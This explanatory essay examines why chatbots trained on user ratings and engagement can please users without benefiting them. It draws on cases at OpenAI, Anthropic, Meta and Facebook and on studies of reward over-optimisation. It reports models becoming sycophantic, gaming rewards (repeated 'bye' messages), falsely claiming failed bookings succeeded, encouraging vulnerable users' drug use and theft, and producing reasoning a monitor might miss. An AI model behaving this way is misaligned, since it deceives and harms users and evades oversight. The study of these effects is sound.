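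Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The quoted words do not establish this, because a company can make better use of feedback without giving it more weight, for example by filtering out unreliable clicks. A high rank on LM Arena would not show which approach OpenAI had taken, since a flattering model can also win votes.

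Executives then released GPT-5.2 over the objections of some employees, who wanted more time to improve it. Schechner and colleagues do not report that these employees considered the model unsafe. OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at work tasks. The Information reports that ChatGPT had reached 910 million weekly users by then, short of the billion OpenAI had hoped for by the end of 2025. Both updates changed personality and ability, so one cannot tell from the recovery how much warmth contributed.

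Complaints also continued after the recovery. In July 2026, ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026) reported that users found ChatGPT's answers "bland". Later that month, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, about seven months behind schedule.

Facebook saw a similar trade-off more clearly in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), describes how the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". It trained a model to predict the bad ratings and tested a version of the news feed that moved such posts down. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a weaker version, which left more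 of these posts in place but did not reduce visits.

In this case, both conflicting signals came from users. People said certain posts were bad for the world, but they visited less when Facebook showed them fewer of those posts. The company had a reasonable estimate of how much the stronger version would reduce visits, and decided the drop was too large.

### Retiring GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer versions had the warmth and creative ability people had asked for. The announcement did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models.

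The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because OpenAI had made GPT-4o harder to reach before citing its low use as a reason to withdraw it. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, To Vima notes that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

The remaining users were unusually committed. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one demanding "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". The #keep4o campaign rejected descriptions of the model as excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous, and said people relied on it for professional, creative and clinical stability.

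Both sides could point to serious cases. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who used the model, thought that removing it could lead to suicides. But the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, called the model "very sycophantic" and said it had kept many people glued to it.

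These accounts show that GPT-4o mattered a great deal to some people, for better or worse. Whether it helped more people than it harmed is unclear, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared with another model. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, and its announcement described no plan to study what happened to the people who lost access.

### When users' complaints were right

In early August 2025, some users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. As complaints persisted, it investigated and found three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic admitted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

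One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. Another sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the system overlook the most probable next piece of text. The symptoms varied between models and computing platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

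The routing bug shows how an average can hide a serious problem. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. The overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points (0.8% of 20). A test of 1,000 tasks, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, would almost certainly not detect that change. But someone whose requests kept going to the wrong server would experience the full 20-point drop. Some people's requests did keep going to the wrong server, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

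On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic saw the spike in complaints but did not immediately connect it with the traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

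In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither internal evaluations nor employees' own use initially reproduced the faults. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because some users had complained that it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests suggested that the change would make Claude much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to restore the old setting, but most people kept the new one, so someone looking only at usage might have concluded that they were content. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change "the wrong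 tradeoff".

A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude lose its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It then forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. In response, Anthropic promised that more of its employees would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

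On 16 April Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During its investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users were well placed to notice these faults. A programmer whose assistant forgets the task will probably notice and has no reason to like it, whereas someone flattered by a chatbot may enjoy the conversation and never complain. Anthropic says specific descriptions and reproducible examples helped it find the causes. Such reports resemble an expert tester's notes more than a count of thumbs-down clicks, because they give engineers something to investigate.

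### Which disagreements become public

Outsiders learned of these disagreements in different ways.

| Case | Users | Staff or outside experts | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, 2020 | Rated posts as bad for the world, but visited less when they saw fewer | Staff built a stronger and a weaker filter | Reporters obtained internal information |
| GPT-4o's training, 2024–25 | Preferred the answers and returned more | Some staff warned against overusing feedback | People who worked on the model spoke to reporters |
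| Llama 4 on LM Arena, 2025 | Voted a customised version into second place | LM Arena objected to how Meta presented it | Outsiders questioned the result |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Complained about lost models and a colder tone | Clinicians judged it safer | Users protested online |
| GPT-4o's retirement, 2026 | Few used it daily, but many protested | Officials found its harms hard to contain | OpenAI announced it, and insiders described the internal reasons |
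| Claude, 2025 and 2026 | Complained of worse answers | Internal tests initially missed the faults | Anthropic published its findings |

In most of these cases, outsiders learned what had happened inside the company only after something had gone wrong or many people were angry. Reporters have little to investigate when a launch that staff doubted turns out well. If staff persuade a company to abandon a bad candidate, the public may never learn that it existed.

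This can greatly distort the apparent record of expert judgement. Suppose testers object to 20 releases, and 4 of them turn out badly. Three of those become public scandals, and reporters discover that testers had objected. The other 16 releases turn out well, and only one of the objections to them becomes known. An outsider would see four objections, three of them justified, and might conclude that testers' objections are right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

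The same problem affects the record of user complaints. Anthropic wrote its two reports after finding real faults, and a company has little reason to publish an investigation that finds nothing. Anthropic noted in both reports that complaints vary even when nothing unusual is happening, but it did not give the number of false alarms. Most of the OpenAI cases concern GPT-4o or the reaction to its replacement, so they are not fully independent of each other. A fair estimate for either group would need a record of objections and complaints compiled before the outcomes were known.

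## Why high ratings and real benefit can separate

Test users preferred HH, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and their preference may well have been sincere. But a thumbs-up records how one answer seems to one person who has just read it, while a developer deciding on a release needs to know whether the new version will leave people better off. Theoretical work on chatbots and recommendation systems explains how approval and benefit can diverge, and when choosing the most popular version makes things worse.

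### Why a sincere rating can mislead

Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive, or may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. If shared mistakes are an important cause, ratings should be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as John Schulman suspected. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

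People also usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. If a chatbot wrongly says that a particular television has it, the shopper will be pleased with the advice until the television arrives. A rating given before then reflects the benefit the shopper expects, which the chatbot can raise by being too optimistic. In their study, the average rating of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after buyers learned whether their purchases met their needs.

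*Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, makes a similar argument about personal advice and recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret. It adds that a user's satisfaction leaves out effects on other people. When someone asks about a quarrel with a sister, for example, only the person asking can rate the answer.

A third problem is that users don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which reads web pages that users never see before they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In another of its examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors can't tell whether the installation failed, and if they assume it went well, hiding errors earns better ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on such ratings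 will make its work look better than it is, sacrifice real value to make a good impression (for instance by filling the screen with needless detail), or do both.

Finally, a few people may rate strategically to push the model towards what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, for one existing training method, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the value of the result in the worst case. This is a serious concern for a small panel of annotators. Unless many people coordinate, it probably matters less for ChatGPT, where one person's clicks have little effect.

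### What a high score predicts

Suppose a developer has many candidate versions and measures how much users approve of each. Approval can be written as

A = B + E,

where A is measured approval, B is the true benefit to users, and E is everything else that affects approval. Assume that B and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0. B has a variance of 1 and E has a variance of s².

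To find the expected benefit of a version that scores a, choose a number m so that B − mA is uncorrelated with A. The covariance of B − mA with A is 1 − m(1 + s²), which is zero when m = 1/(1 + s²). Because the variables are normal, B − mA is then independent of A, and its mean stays at 0 whatever the score. The expected value of B when A = a is therefore ma, or

expected benefit = a / (1 + s²).

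If s = 1, a version that scores 2 has an expected benefit of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. On average, half of its high score comes from error. Its actual benefit varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so it has about an 8% chance of being worse than the average candidate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a more general form of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and point out that expected benefit always rises with the score. Under these assumptions, the most popular model version is still the best choice if the developer can measure only approval, but it will tend to be less beneficial than its score suggests.

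A larger A/B test removes only part of the error. Suppose the error variance s² is 1, of which 0.1 comes from chance variation among test users and 0.9 from differences in how pleasing the versions are. With ten times as many users, the chance part falls to 0.01, and the expected benefit of a version that scores 2 rises only from 1 to 1.05.

### When training produces the error

The formula no longer holds if E is a pleasing tone that training can increase while reducing B. Suppose training adds 2 units of pleasing tone and removes 0.5 units of benefit, because praise replaces useful criticism. Approval then rises by 1.5 units. If the candidates differ only in how much of this training they received, the one with the highest approval benefits users least.

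More generally, let c be the covariance between B and E. The same derivation gives

expected benefit = a(1 + c) / (1 + s² + 2c).

When c is below −1, a higher score predicts less benefit. With s = 2 and c = −1.5, for example, a version that scores 2 has an expected benefit of −0.5. c can be below −1 only if s is greater than 1, meaning that the candidates differ more in how pleasing they are than in how useful. That could easily be true of the finalists for a release, since they have all passed the same tests of ability.

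Training relies on a reward model to identify pleasing qualities, and that model may have learned odd patterns from its data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training will make such a behaviour more common. In the idealised reinforcement learning they study, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(kr) than the answers that don't.

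Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and correcting answers 0. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if k = 1 and 76% of the time if k = 2. A model that almost never agreed with the claim before training would change very little.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user had suggested something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored every answer with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On the others, optimising for the same reward made the model correct users more often. Training on human preferences can therefore encourage sycophancy on a large minority of questions even if the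 reward model usually scores corrections higher.

### Over-optimisation

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, measured what happens as training pushes a model further towards a high reward. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family to score highly on the smaller reward models.

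The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward, set to zero for the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's answers have changed. To calculate the divergence, one samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the answers are typically about 55 times as likely as before, the divergence is about 4 and d is about 2. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they shrink. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it.

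With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, falls to 0.98 at d = 5, and returns to zero at about d = 7.4. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than when it started, even if its measured reward is still rising.

Gao and colleagues also studied a simpler method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The curve for this method was d(α − βd), with different constants. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

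Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, since it only makes the gains smaller than they look. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the new answers being unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. They calculate that regularly retraining the reward model on new feedback should also help.

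Later tests have confirmed that measured reward can rise more than true quality, though quality doesn't always fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern of rise and decline remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

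But Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In their experiments with small open models, 41% to 66% of the gain in measured reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their experiments. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), by contrast, a legal-reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

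Wang and colleagues also found that the trained models' faults depended on which answers the reward model scored highly. One reward model gave high scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things, such as laws, novels and towns, in almost every test. Another gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, and models trained on it often avoided answering factual questions. Sycophancy did not increase with either reward model, because neither gave higher scores to answers that adopted a user's mistake.

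How far a developer can safely train also depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible improvement that grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, or d². Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no reliable gain. Data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41%.

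OpenAI has millions of comparisons from its users, so it can train a reward model that predicts their choices well, but accurate prediction doesn't make those choices a better guide to benefit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not address this problem. They could measure how far a reward model's scores differed from those of the rater it was trained to imitate, but not whether the rater was right.

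Users preferred HH in the A/B test. If training had merely exploited errors in a reward model, they should have liked HH less, and the test would probably have shown this. Users' actual approval had risen, so the main gap was between what they approved of and what was good for them.

### More use with less benefit

Engagement metrics have a similar weakness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

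In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the person really wants. The user consumes a series of items, such as videos. After each one, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item that the reflective self wants, and W is the value of what the person could otherwise do with the time, then for each visit

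expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first part of the expression for use is the number of items the person wanted, and the second is the number they then consumed on impulse. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away, so use drops to zero. The table shows some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the product | q | p | Items used | Benefit |
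|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| Much more moreish | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise use from two items to three, but one makes the user better off and the other makes the user worse off. A company that sees only the length of a visit can't tell which change has happened.

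Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the version people use most is not the one that benefits them most, it must either be more moreish or keep them interested for longer while offering less value per item. They compare the second case to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Parts of this fit chatbots well. A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, which can raise p. A chatbot that takes five messages to give an answer it could have given in one is like the series of videos.

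Other assumptions in the model fit chatbots badly. The model treats items as independent draws from a fixed supply, but each answer in a conversation depends on what came before, and ChatGPT's memory carries details into later conversations. Chatbot users have to write the next message, which gives them more chance to stop and think than they would have if a video played automatically. Much of a chatbot's value appears only after the conversation, when the code runs or the job application succeeds. The model also leaves out habit formation. Finally, it assumes that people can accurately estimate how much they benefit from a visit, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that a bad business plan is brilliant will overestimate that benefit.

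*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) adapts the model to systems that adjust to their users, including chatbots. The reflective self decides whether to engage and the impulsive self decides for how long. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. In the model, users can steer such a system towards their real interests by refusing what merely tempts them, but only if they look far enough ahead. An extra click to show disapproval makes this much easier. This is a reason to keep explicit ratings, despite their faults, alongside engagement metrics.

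### What return visits can show

Return visits plausibly reflect real usefulness in part. People tend to stop using a tool that repeatedly fails them, and by their tenth visit they know more about it than they did when they rated its first answer. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models recommendation systems whose users use the service more often when they get more out of it and leave if its quality stays low.

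Kleinberg and colleagues provide some support for this view. People decide whether to visit on reflection, so how many people come, or how often, provides information that visit length doesn't. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the product has probably become harder to stop using. If both increase, users are probably benefiting.

By that reasoning, the higher rate of daily returns was evidence in HH's favour, and OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. But the inference depends on the assumptions that are least likely to hold for chatbots. Flattery can raise people's estimate of how much a chatbot is helping them, and they may come back out of habit or loneliness. A return visit is therefore better evidence of benefit for a coding assistant, whose mistakes soon become obvious, than for a chatbot that someone uses as a confidant.

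The length of the test matters too. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) shows that optimising a recommendation system for engagement can greatly reduce the benefit to its users. It also shows that a different policy, which mixes popular and niche items to learn what each person likes, can achieve nearly the best possible engagement and benefit together. That result holds for a platform that gives almost as much weight to the distant future as to the present, which a developer choosing between versions after a short A/B test does not do.

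These models show that approval and benefit can diverge, and that the danger is greatest when a quality is pleasing, easy for training to increase, and harmful in ways that users notice late or never. We can't determine from the models alone how large the gap was for HH or any other release, because that depends on quantities such as s, c and p. Estimating those quantities requires a measure of benefit separate from ratings and usage data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with the time they actually spent.

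## Experiments that train models on user ratings

Theory suggests that training a model on approval can make it less useful, or even harmful. To investigate how often this happens, researchers have trained models on annotators' preferences, ratings from simulated users, and the reactions of real users of Meta's chatbots.

### Evidence from annotators' preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and found that all five were sycophantic. They praised an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it. They sometimes gave up correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to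 27%.

To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃).

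Here f₁ is 1 if answer A has more of the first feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight w₁ measures how much that feature matters to annotators, and σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score difference into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

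Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators' choices therefore rewarded accuracy and, to some extent, agreement with users.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive, sycophantic answers that confirmed them. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The judges did not hold the misconceptions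 themselves, so users who do might prefer the sycophantic answers more often.

During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

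Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a clearer exception. They asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the user's opinion changed the comments. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments made the model more sycophantic when they scored the comments with the reward model UltraRM, but less sycophantic when they used another reward model, Starling-RM. Starling-RM was trained only on AI-generated preferences, while UltraRM's training data also included human preferences. Starling-RM was also smaller, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have been too weak to learn that people like agreement.

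These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour agreement on a large minority of questions. The same training method can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward model and the questions.

A developer can also change the reward. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. Selecting comments with the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy for both reward models. Shapira and colleagues later derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with a false claim more often:

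penalty = (1/k) log(m₁/m₀).

As before, k is the strength of training and r is an answer's reward. The average of e^(kr) is m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones. No penalty is needed if m₀ is larger than m₁. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 1 and correcting answers scored 0, so the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

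### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Users usually reveal much more about themselves than annotators do, so a model trained on their ratings could learn to treat people differently according to what each will reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another language model then played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.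 Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs data better than methods that need paired examples.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out the risks |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
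| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan "a clever one" and suggested keeping track of the stock so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

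### Targeting a small minority

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, because many people who want to break a habit would prefer honest advice to encouragement to continue. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement. The model could read each user's profile, which described the person as either independent or easily influenced.

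Even when only 2% of users in training were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on a user group that was 10% vulnerable. They gave it two versions of a fictional restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking a little to get through the working week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but warned him about relapse when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

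In another test, the profiles did not mention vulnerability, but vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to tell the two groups apart even faster. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to work out the difference during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

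The way the researchers chose training examples may partly explain how 2% of users could have so much influence. If the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations comes from a single pool, vulnerable users could supply up to 2/6.25, or 32%, of the positive examples. Something similar could happen in a real product, because so few people rate answers. If people who enjoy being validated click thumbs-up more often than others, they will have a disproportionate influence on training.

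### Tests and fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of Sharma's sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original model. The sycophancy tests involve tasks like answering quiz questions and commenting on poems, and include none of the personal details that triggered the harmful advice.

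The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' test scores, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training worked better. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from making them. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this discouragement as harmful, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, it caught most harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline cases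 that remained.

The researchers also asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case it also wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." This reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt to get it. Still, it suggests that a monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning could miss this kind of behaviour.

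### How realistic the simulated users are

All of these ratings came from simulated users. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful advice, the booking tool failed every time, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. The 2% figure is also a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable.

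The training in the main experiments was also simpler than at commercial developers such as OpenAI and Meta, because it used user ratings as the only reward instead of combining several. The models were small and, by late 2026, well behind the best available. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but a more capable judge might also detect more of it.

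Some of the assumptions are easy to defend. Even a sensible user will be pleased to hear that a booking succeeded if they cannot see that it failed. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real annotators led models to mislead those annotators about factual and programming questions. The targeting result requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that the model can distinguish them from the rest.

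The experiments are good evidence that training a model only on user ratings it can exploit can lead it to harm some users in ways that common tests miss. They are weaker evidence about a product like ChatGPT, where other rewards may discourage this behaviour.

### Heart reactions on Meta AI

Han and colleagues tested a more realistic combination of rewards on real users. They used heart reactions to messages from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using it. New users who hearted a share of answers ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that getting people to give more hearts would bring them back.

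Hearts are rare, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the answers had one. They used it to train a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The other two rewards, both based on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions.

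| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart counts come from a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The aggressive version's 28% increase is far too large to be due to chance. The moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but people send many prompts each and some give hearts more readily than others.

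The extra hearts came mainly with a change of tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Among the most common uses of the chatbot, the increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These conversations often have no clear right answer, so users may find it hard to tell whether advice that feels good is sound.

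The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, not from the people in the A/B test. Only differences between such scores have a clear meaning, so a loss of 16% does not mean that the model became 16% less useful. But the larger weight on hearts caused the larger loss in helpfulness, and safety scores also fell in both versions. According to the paper's summary, training increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which does not fairly describe the aggressive version.

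The aggressive version also learned to exploit the reward. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model began to end conversations for no reason, and sent a series of farewells to one user who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw repeated farewells only from this version, but the moderate version already used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. It told one user who had just greeted it that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

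OpenAI's HH, which also had a reward based on user ratings, had the opposite fault of doing too much to keep users talking. Developers therefore can't assume that training on user approval will always cause the same problem. The problem depends partly on when users give their ratings, and a test for one fault may not detect another.

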